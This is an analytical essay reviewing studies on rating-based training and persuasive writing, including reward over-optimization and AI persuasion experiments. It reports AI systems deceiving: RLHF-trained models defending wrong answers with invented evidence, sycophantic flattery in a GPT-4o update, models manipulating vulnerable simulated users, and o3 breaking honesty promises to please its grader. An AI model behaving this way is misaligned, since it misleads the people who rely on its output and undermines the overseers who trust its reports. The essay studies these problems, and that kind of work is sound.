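Overclaiming might be riskier if recipients had something to lose. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) created such a situation with a ten-question quiz. Each question had two possible answers and concerned general knowledge, a common illusion or the future. The 888 quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 Anthropic model) or a human who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer the human argued for.

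For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input might not help. They were not allowed to search the web, so they could judge an argument only by what they already knew. Compliance here means choosing the answer the persuader argued for.

| | Claude | Paid human persuaders |
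|---|---|---|
| Compliance when arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Compliance when arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Effect of truthful persuasion on accuracy | +12.2 pp | +7.8 pp |
| Effect of deceptive persuasion on accuracy | −15.1 pp | −7.8 pp |

The last two rows compare the results with those of people who worked alone, who answered 70.2% of questions correctly. These comparisons measure the persuaders' influence better than compliance does, because compliance counts people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. Claude beat the paid humans at both raising and lowering accuracy, and its lead was larger when it was deceptive. That doesn't necessarily mean Claude is better at lying than at telling the truth, because the high starting accuracy left truthful persuaders less room to raise it than deceptive persuaders had to lower it.

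A second study used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the questions about the future with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 8.3 points, and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 17.5 points. On the types of question that both studies used, DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than the first study's human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers (34.7% compliance against 28.2%). This comparison is weaker because participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

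The models' advantage shrank as the quiz went on. When Claude argued for wrong answers, compliance fell by about 1.6 points with each question. At that rate, it would fall from about 53% on the first question to 39% on the tenth, still slightly above the human persuaders' average. Compliance did not decline significantly when Claude argued for right answers, or when human persuaders argued for either right or wrong ones. DeepSeek showed the same pattern.

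Liu and colleagues then looked at quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the model argued for the wrong one, and so presumably knew the model was wrong. Overall compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% before such an experience to 60.5% after it, about the level the human persuaders had throughout. Compliance with DeepSeek fell from 67.0% to 57.4%. After the same experience with a human persuader, compliance barely changed (60.0% before and 59.1% after).

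This looks like the car accident experiment, in which one mistake made people doubt everything else a confident witness said. But these analyses were exploratory, and nobody randomly assigned quiz takers to catch the model in an error. Quiz takers who knew more answers would catch more errors and follow less advice. They followed human persuaders at a stable rate, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. People may also have grown tired of the models' style. Another language model counted repeated rhetorical and grammatical patterns in the conversations and found an average of 5.3 for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for humans.

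Liu and colleagues think Claude's confident wording helped it persuade people. Claude used extreme words such as "completely" more often than the human persuaders did, and persuaders who used them more got more compliance. DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude, yet was less persuasive overall. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, newer models used fewer such words than people, and adjusting for this did not reduce AI's lead. Extreme wording may make an unsupported answer to a quiz question more persuasive, because the recipient has little else to judge it by, but it doesn't seem to explain AI's persuasiveness in general.

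### When overclaiming costs the writer

Recipients penalize overclaiming only if they discover it and can do something about it. They are more likely to discover it if they can easily check the claim or already know the subject. Discovery harms the writer more if they will deal with her again or can impose a penalty, such as refusing her a job. An overclaim benefits her on average when the gain is larger than the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss that follows, so a recipient who is sure to find out but cannot penalize her harms her no more than one who never finds out.

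The timing of the discovery also matters. An expert who spots an exaggeration before deciding can say no, but a recipient who finds out afterward has already signed or paid, and can penalize the writer only through a later decision.

People sometimes hold back when they expect more decisions to follow. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment on a joint venture in which one player, the leader, had private information about the returns and could recommend that the others invest. Investing often benefited the leader more than the followers, but leaders passed up some recommendations that might have made them money to protect their credibility.

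Evidence from outside the laboratory fits parts of this account. Teigen and Juanchich cite research on brands that express certainty in their advertising to get more engagement on social media, where readers can respond in a second and have no reason to check the claim. But engagement is closer to a rating than to a purchase. Scientific reviewers are experts who can reject a paper, yet in Kusumegi and colleagues' data, promotional language was associated with a lower chance of publication only among AI-assisted papers. Even experts may therefore penalize promotional language only when something else about the text seems wrong or the research behind it is weak.

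A penalty can also come from someone other than the recipient. The University of Zurich team's AI accounts invented life stories that posters on Reddit could not verify, and the team got into trouble only after the experiment became public.

The conditions give different predictions for a one-off petition, a job application and a yearly appeal.

| | Petition | Job application | Yearly appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
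| Can the recipient check? | Yes, but few would bother | Yes, in an interview | Only with difficulty |
| Does the recipient know the subject? | Usually not well | Usually | Not in detail |
| Will they deal with the writer again? | Hardly | Within days | Every year |
| Can they impose a penalty? | Hardly | Yes, by rejecting the applicant | Yes, by no longer giving |

Overclaiming in a petition should do the campaign almost no harm. Signing takes a minute, and the signer may never think about it again. If signing also means accepting updates from the organization, a few people might later learn that a claim was wrong and unsubscribe. But the gain may also be small. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, more facts did not bring in more signatures, and there is no obvious reason invented facts would do better.

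The job applicant runs a much larger risk, because interviewers base their questions on her letter. Suppose, in another invented example, that an honest letter leads to an interview 20% of the time and an interview leads to an offer 30% of the time, so a hundred honest letters produce six offers. If she instead writes that she "led" a fundraising campaign that she helped with for three months, she gets an interview 30% of the time. Her chance of an offer after the interview drops to 5% if the interviewer asks about the campaign and stays at 30% otherwise.

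If half the interviewers ask, 100 inflated letters lead to 30 interviews but only about five offers. A developer who counted only interviews would conclude that inflation raises success by half, even though it reduces the number of offers. Inflation leads to more offers only if fewer than 40% of interviewers ask. Some employers may ask that rarely, especially since people in Sah and colleagues' experiment checked confident advisers less. But if the applicant is hired, her manager will have months to find out what the letter meant by "leading".

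The hospice's regular donors will hear from the coordinator again but can hardly check what she says. They never see the family whose life she says their gift transformed, and no single fact would prove the promise false. They might begin to doubt it only when next year's letter describes the same need and makes the same promise. A few may then stop giving without saying why, and the coordinator could easily blame the economy.

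Such a loss can take years to outweigh the gain. Suppose a plain letter brings in $1,200 from regular donors every year. An exaggerated one brings in $1,400 the first year, but each year 10% of the remaining donors lose faith and leave. It raises $1,260 in the second year, still more than the plain letter, and $1,134 in the third. The hospice's total income from the exaggerated letters is still about $15 ahead after four years, but by the end of the fifth it is $267 behind, and about a third of the regular donors have left.

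## What happens when training maximizes approval

A coordinator who sends an exaggerated letter every year harms one charity, but a developer that trains on ratings can make an assistant write that way for all its users. Whether the assistant's letters get worse depends more on the kind of mistakes raters make than on how weakly ratings track success. Random mistakes only make training inefficient, but more training makes the letters worse if raters consistently like something that recipients respond to badly.

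### Choosing the best-rated of 16 drafts

Random mistakes still leave room for a small gain. Suppose that, across messages, ratings and true effects follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. For two messages picked at random, the chance that the higher-rated one is also the more effective one is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The 58% in O'Keefe's review therefore implies a ρ of about 0.25. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If an assistant writes 16 drafts of a letter and keeps the one with the highest rating, that draft's true effect should be 0.25 × 1.77 = 0.44 standard deviations above an average draft's. Choosing the draft by its true effect would raise this to 1.77 standard deviations.

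Either gain is small in practice. If messages vary as little as Tappin and Hewitt estimate, one of these standard deviations is about one point on a 100-point opinion scale, so choosing by ratings gains less than half a point. About a third of the time, the top-rated draft would be less persuasive than an average one. But the expected gain is positive, and choosing from 1,000 drafts would raise it to 0.81 standard deviations. Under these assumptions, selecting on a weak rating never lowers persuasiveness on average, however strongly a developer selects on it.

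The calculation assumes that the 16 drafts differ from one another as O'Keefe's messages did, and that 58% is the true figure. The confidence interval for that figure is roughly 50% to 66%, so the gain could be anywhere between zero and 0.85. The calculation also assumes that a higher rating brings the same improvement at the top of the range as in the middle. The exact bell shape matters less. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selecting for ever higher ratings keeps finding items of higher true value if true value has no ceiling, rating errors are independent of true value, and very large errors are rare enough. There is no such guarantee if a few drafts get extremely high ratings by accident.

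*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested this kind of selection with real people. At each turn of a conversation, researchers generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. This made some models substantially more persuasive. However, the reward model did not predict how much a reader would like the reply.

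### A rating that rises while success falls

Now suppose that raters always prefer stronger claims. Let x be the strength of the claims in a letter, let the rating equal x, and let success with recipients equal

x − x²/4.

The first term is what a stronger claim gains by being more impressive, and the second is what it loses with recipients who discover that it is inaccurate. The loss grows with the square of x because a stronger claim is both more likely to fail a check and more damaging when it does. For the hospice, the scale might look like this.

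| Strength (x) | What the letter says a gift will do | Rating | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Pay for about an hour of nursing | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Help a family through a hard night | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Transform a family's life | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Save a family | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Save every family in the county | 5 | −1.25 |

Success peaks at a claim strength of x = 2 and returns to zero at x = 4, while the rating keeps rising. The higher-rated of two drafts is also the more successful one only if their strengths add up to less than 4. A coordinator who always prefers the stronger claim would therefore pick the more successful of two modest drafts but the less successful of two bold ones.

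This can mislead a developer who tests ratings before training on them. If the assistant's drafts are spread evenly between 0 and 2, ratings and success correlate at .97, and the developer would reasonably conclude that ratings are an excellent reward signal. After enough training, the drafts might be spread between 2 and 4, where the correlation is −.97. The test was accurate, but it covered only drafts from before training.

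Whether success falls depends on the recipients. It could plausibly rise and then fall among people who check what they are told and can act on what they find, like the quiz takers who followed Claude's advice less often after presumably catching an error.

For recipients who don't check claims, like the people in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' conversations who rarely noticed false ones, persuasion may level off or keep rising as claims get stronger. Nobody seems to have directly measured how persuasion changes with claim strength. That would require sending versions of the same letter, with claims of different strengths, to recipients who can check them.

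Strength of claims is only one candidate for x. A letter could also be longer or warmer than its recipients want and still please a rater who has to read to the end.

### Optimizing past the peak

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage at which increasing the proxy reward decreases the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on the large model's choices between pairs of responses. As they optimized a language model's responses for a proxy model's score, either by picking the best of n responses or by reinforcement learning, the gold score rose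 at first and later fell.

When they picked the best of n responses, the gold score followed the formula

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The distance d measures how far the selection has moved the output from what the language model would ordinarily write. (It is the square root of a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) With α = 1 and β = 1/4, this is exactly the hospice's curve, and the smaller model's score rose roughly in proportion to d, as the rating does there. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt and then tested it on up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

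Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may score a very long answer highly even when the extra length doesn't help. Random error can't explain the fall, because they show that the gold score must keep rising with the proxy if true rewards and independent errors are both normally distributed.

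Larger reward models and more data reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model worked much like stopping the training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard.

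But the gold reward model was itself trained on contractors' rankings, so the experiments measured how training exploits the gap between a reward model and the raters it imitates. A writing assistant has a second gap, between the raters and the recipients, and more ratings can't close it. Gao and colleagues name a similar omission as their main limitation. People may choose a response that only appears to be what they want, and the experiments don't account for this.

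### More convincing, but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) checked real people's judgments of two language models' work. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model with a reward model based on either general chat preferences or people's judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

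Other people then judged the output, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Incorrect outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 pp | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
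| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 pp | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 pp | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 pp |

After training, the models' output was barely more correct than before. The question-answering model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote less readable code and made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

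This result is evidence both for and against training writing assistants on ratings. Training on one group's approval made the arguments more convincing to a different group, who judged the answers but had not supplied the training preferences. Judged only on persuasion, the training worked, but it did so partly through invented evidence, and the readers had three minutes and would never deal with the writer again.

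Training for approval can also make text vaguer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF significantly increased the share of responses that got a perfect satisfaction score. On a test of political neutrality, RLHF also increased weasel words by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and unverified claims by 4.2%. Weasel words commit the writer to very little, so they are hard to prove wrong. A developer who screened a writing assistant's drafts only for exaggeration would miss them.

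### Simulated audiences

The experiments closest to training a persuasive writing assistant use language models as the audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who compared two versions of each message, and the researchers trained each writing model on the version the majority preferred. In the variant shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or misleading content.

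| Message and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with misrepresentation or disinformation, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales pitch, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Campaign statement, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Campaign statement, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media post, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media post, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

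False or misleading content became more common in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The paper's summary makes the increases sound more dramatic by giving them in relative terms. For example, it reports a 188.6% increase for Qwen's social media posts, which was a rise of about three percentage points. It also pairs some gains in win rate with increases in harm from a different model or training method. In Llama's social media posts, disinformation fell while the win rate rose, so winning over an audience doesn't always require more disinformation.

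When real people were asked which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, they chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 pairs (56.2%), almost exactly its win rate with the simulated audience. Approval therefore did not fall as misrepresentation rose. However, these people did not buy the products, so they had no chance to discover false details. In one pitch, the trained model invented the claim that a watch case was made of silicone, and a buyer would discover the invention only when the watch arrived.

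Later researchers based the reward on changes in belief instead of on preferences. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of 1,221 criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence. A larger one played a juror, who reported a probability of conviction after each of three speeches. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

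With a skeptical juror, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smallest model. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when they played a seller showing a house or a nutritionist advising a patient, tasks they had never trained on.

Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 trials, adjusting for how strong each case was, and found that false information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most closely associated with conviction. Logical argument was also associated with it, so honest methods worked too, but the reward didn't favor them over dishonest ones. As training went on, the model also became worse at recognizing its own fabrications when asked about them, so a developer couldn't count on it to flag the false claims in its own letters.

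This is evidence against a peak for recipients like the simulated juror, whose belief kept increasing as the fabrications multiplied. But the juror was a language model, and models judge persuasive replies differently from people. A real defense lawyer would also have objected to an invented witness. Rewarding changed beliefs avoids relying on ratings, but it still rewards any falsehood the recipient fails to catch.

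### Thumbs and hearts

Developers have also trained deployed assistants on the approval of ordinary users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update, fully released on April 25, 2025, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

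OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good. A small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' positive signals, then began withdrawing it on April 28. The company had no specific test for sycophancy. It says that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably contributed, but nobody has published a comparison that isolates their effect.

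Meta tested a similar signal under more controlled conditions. Users of its chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, called a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and gave it different weights alongside the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the moderate weight produced 9.7% more hearts than no weight, and the highest weight produced 28% more. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the drop in helpfulness was largest at the highest weight. The clearest change was a more positive and bubbly tone, and over-optimization led the model to close with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

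Before this training, the reward model had predicted changes in the rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot with a correlation of .95. After training, real users did give more hearts, as the model predicted, but someone can give a heart to a cheerful goodbye without having got anything useful from the conversation. Meta chose the signal because users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be active a week or two later. But that correlation came from comparing different users, and those who already like a chatbot may both give it hearts and come back.

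Average ratings can also hide harm to a few users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A writing assistant might learn which writers like hearing that their angry complaint is perfect and tell only them so. Reviewers who spot-checked its work with other writers would find nothing wrong.

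### Writing for the grader

Long training can make a model sensitive to what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores its output. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

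| Saved version | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a broader set of coding tests, the models also increasingly chose the code style they predicted the grader would prefer over the one they predicted users or developers would prefer.

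These were coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested. But the same tendency would also be a problem in a writing assistant. A capable model might predict that donors will find draft B's promise hollow and write it anyway because the grader will like it. As long as graders and recipients want the same thing, nobody could tell such a model from one that writes for the recipient.

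### Approval and regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on writers who later regret a message they approved. The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions and actions. In the last group, some users asked for complete scripts for breakups, family arguments or job interviews and seemed ready to use them word for word.

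Severe cases of each were rare, occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In about 270 conversations (0.018%), users appeared to have acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through. Many regretted it at once and said the words hadn't sounded like them. Some recipients blocked or rejected them, and some conflicts got worse.

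We can't estimate from these cases how often AI-drafted personal messages go wrong. The classifiers looked for regret as one of their signs, so people whose messages went well would rarely appear among the harmed. Some bad outcomes may also be missing, because people might not come back to tell Claude about them. We don't know the total number of such messages, and some of these people might have sent something worse on their own.

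To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings for such conversations with the average for the whole set.

| What the conversation affected | Moderate or severe risk of harm | Signs that the harm had happened |
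|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Personal decisions and actions | Above average | Well below average |

Users tended to approve of conversations in which they risked handing over their judgment. The researchers found this pattern consistently across topics, so a tendency among people who discuss relationships to give more thumbs-up ratings doesn't fully explain it.

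The difference between the columns suggests that ratings depend on when users give them. A user who has just received a moving message to send to an ex-partner can judge how it reads, but not how the ex-partner will take it. After the reply arrives, the user's rating can reflect the outcome. But the low ratings are partly a result of the definition. The signs of harmful actions and value judgments often included the user's regret, and people seldom give a thumbs-up to something they regret.

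Distorted beliefs are different because the people who hold them usually don't know they are wrong. Most users in these cases expressed continued belief instead of regret, which would explain why their ratings stayed high. Asking for ratings later wouldn't help much. The same would be true of donors who believed draft B's promise and never learned otherwise.

People who rate a conversation are also unusual. On Meta's chatbot, only about one message in a thousand got a heart, and hearts were concentrated in areas such as emotional bonding with the AI and personal writing. Suppose 1,000 people each send a message that an assistant drafted. Before sending, 100 of them rate their drafts, giving 90 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. Later, 400 of the messages go badly, but only ten of the disappointed senders come back to leave a thumbs-down. The developer would record 82% approval, even though 40%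 of the messages went badly.

Selection can also work in the other direction. Sharma and colleagues note that people often use the buttons to complain, so feedback may overrepresent problematic conversations. Users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The result is therefore good evidence that approval doesn't reveal these risks, but weaker evidence that users prefer the riskier reply when they have a choice.

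The researchers tested that choice with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgment, generated 32 responses to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from larger and larger samples. The share of responses that took over the user's judgment did not change substantially as the samples grew, though the program that classified the responses was inconsistent, which could hide a modest change. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had seemed to encourage such responses. The reward model, which was trained on broader aims, did not strongly encourage them, but it did not correct the problem either.

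## Reward signals for a writing assistant

The case against ratings also depends on whether a developer can get a better reward signal. There are at least five possible signals for the hospice's letter.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reflect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's immediate rating | Within seconds | Her taste and her knowledge of the hospice | Everything the donors do |
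| Writer's rating after the result | After about eight weeks | Whether she is happy with how it went | What the other draft would have raised |
| Panel of likely recipients | Within days | How donors judge a letter they have to read | Whether they would open it at home and give |
| Measured attitude change | Within days | How far the letter moves opinion | Whether anyone acts on the new opinion |
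| Field outcome | After weeks or months | Gifts and requests to leave the mailing list | Whether the letter misled the donors who gave |

### Rewarding clicks

Meta ran the largest test of a field outcome as a reward. It offers Facebook advertisers a tool that suggests variations on text they have written. Advertisers can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of an ad. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of AdLlama, a model for this tool.

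The preference data came from ads for which people had written several texts. These ads yielded about 7 million pairs with the same image, title and target audience, so that only the body text differed. In each pair, the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) counted as the preferred one. Clicks from thousands of Facebook users thus replaced the judgments that contractors make in ordinary training.

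A reward model trained on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, no better than human ratings did in O'Keefe's review. Chance explains part of this low score. If two ads have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 views (the minimum in the data), the better ad will get more clicks only about 71% of the time.

Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the language model write ads with a high value of

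reward − β × drift − α × length.

Drift measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β and α set the sizes of the drift and length penalties, respectively. The length penalty was necessary because the model tended to write longer and longer ads. Suppose β is 0.2 and α is 0.01. An ad with a reward of 2.0, a drift of 3 and a length of 50 scores 0.9. A longer ad with a reward of 2.3, a drift of 4 and a length of 90 scores 0.6, despite its higher reward.

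Even with both penalties, the text became repetitive or irrelevant when training went on too long. To decide when to stop, Jiang and colleagues used a small number of human judgments and a second reward model trained on different data. Ratings were still useful because people can recognize nonsense that a model that predicts clicks scores highly.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate curated ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (about 3.3%, compared with 3.1%), with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations (an average of 19.9, compared with 16.8), but no more ads.

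Writers' choices and outcomes therefore moved in the same direction. Training on recipients' behavior did not produce text that writers refused to use. But the extra variations may have caused some of the extra clicks, because Meta's system favors the best-performing version of an ad, and more versions give it more to choose from.

The experiment also leaves open whether clicks are a better reward than ratings, since Jiang and colleagues did not test a model trained on advertisers' ratings. Clicks are a proxy for purchases, which advertisers want but the researchers didn't use because they are too rare and make a much noisier signal. The researchers did not report whether AdLlama's ads were more or less accurate.

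### Comparing messages or copying the best ones

A developer with records of past results could train a model to imitate the most successful texts, though this seems to add little. Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* describes an experiment by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu at an online wine retailer. A model trained on five years of the company's most successful emails did about as well as human writers, but its emails cost far less to produce.

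*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared imitation with a reward model, using two open models of very different sizes. Training them on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations raised their effect on opinions by only 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Choosing their replies with a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's belief would change, raised the effect by 2.32 points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

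Imitation copies everything in a successful message, whether or not it helped, as did the training on Reddit comments that had earned deltas. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) describes an earlier success with comparisons, in which Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra trained language models on the results of randomized email tests. The models' subject lines got higher click-through rates than human-written ones.

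The belief-change reward model helped commercial models much less, raising their effect by 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest this is because these models' replies were more alike, which gave the reward model less to choose from. A developer whose assistant already writes well might see a similarly small gain.

### The cost in accuracy

The reward model also lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, whereas imitating successful conversations raised it by 4.89 points. Other ways of increasing persuasion also reduced accuracy. A newer version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

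The researchers also estimated what would happen if somebody combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinions | 9.4 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in a maximally persuasive one.

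But the false claims may not have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. They see some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims. If so, a developer could remove false claims without losing much persuasive effect. However, the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of how much false claims add to persuasion.

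### "Shocking" headlines

Real behavior can also be a poor training signal when a model learns too simple a lesson from it. OODA Loop's *When AI Learns the Why, It Becomes Smarter and More Responsible* describes work by Tong Wang and K. Sudhir of Yale, who trained models on randomized tests of headlines. *From What Works to Why It Works*, an abstract of the study, reports that after standard training on the winners and losers, the word "shocking" appeared in 43.7% of the model's headlines, up from 0.7%. The model's vocabulary also became narrower and its language more exaggerated.

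Each original test compared a headline containing "shocking" with a few alternatives on a site where most headlines didn't use the word. The data don't cover a site where nearly half of them do. Hospice letters could have the same problem, because a birthday story's success in one mailing is weak evidence of how well the tenth birthday story in a row would do.

Wang and Sudhir's remedy was to teach the model why some headlines work. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) describes how they asked a language model why one headline had beaten another, checked its reasons against the rest of the tests, and used the ones that held up to train the model. People preferred the resulting headlines in 38% of comparisons and the standard ones in 31.5%. The method also reduced clickbait without targeting it, while penalizing clickbait directly did not improve the headlines on every measure.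 But these preferences are ratings, and the abstract reports no new test of clicks, so it isn't clear that the preferred headlines would attract more readers.

### Sparse, late and misleading results

Most users of a writing assistant produce far less data than Facebook does. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* that even a large online store can have too little data. They tested product titles on a million items for two weeks, but only a small fraction of the items got many views. A model trained on 50,000 pairs from such tests beat the human-written titles only 42.1% of the time.

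The researchers then divided the training pairs by how often shoppers had seen the item. Models trained on pairs with at most 100 views picked the better title 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for those trained on pairs with more than 500 views. The researchers improved their results by giving more weight to large differences in clicks and to differences that recurred in a duplicate test. They also changed how the model produced candidate titles. The improved system raised clicks by 1.11% and revenue by 1.02% compared with human-written titles. The company could overcome the noise because it could run every test twice, which the hospice can't do.

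Records of past mailings are easier to get than experiments, but they can mislead a developer. Loghmani notes that outside factors such as time trends may influence both what an organization writes and how people respond. Suppose that 6% of donors reply in December and 3% in June, regardless of the letter's content, and that the hospice mails equally often in both months. If 80% of its December letters include a patient's story but only 20% of its June letters do, letters with a story will have a reply rate of 5.4% and letters without one 3.6%. A model trained on these records would learn to include stories, even though they have no effect on replies in this example. Loghmani proposes a statistical correction for such confounding, but it can only correct for the factors it includes. Sending two versions to randomly chosen donors in the same week avoids the problem.

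Privacy limits the use of outcomes more for some kinds of writing than for others. Meta and the headline researchers needed only the number of views and clicks for each text. A charity could report how many gifts each letter brought in without naming a donor. But a request for a raise goes to one manager, so a developer could learn the result only by asking the user or reading her inbox. Sharma and colleagues worked with Anthropic's own data, but for privacy reasons they could look only at single conversations, and they often couldn't observe what users did next.

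### Simulated recipients

A developer without enough results could ask a language model to play the role of the recipients. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, show how much worse this works than training on real audience behavior. They used randomized tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015, choosing 2,892 pairs of headlines. The headlines in each pair were for the same article and had clearly different click rates.

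| Model | Share of winning headlines it picked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline got more clicks | 72.1% |
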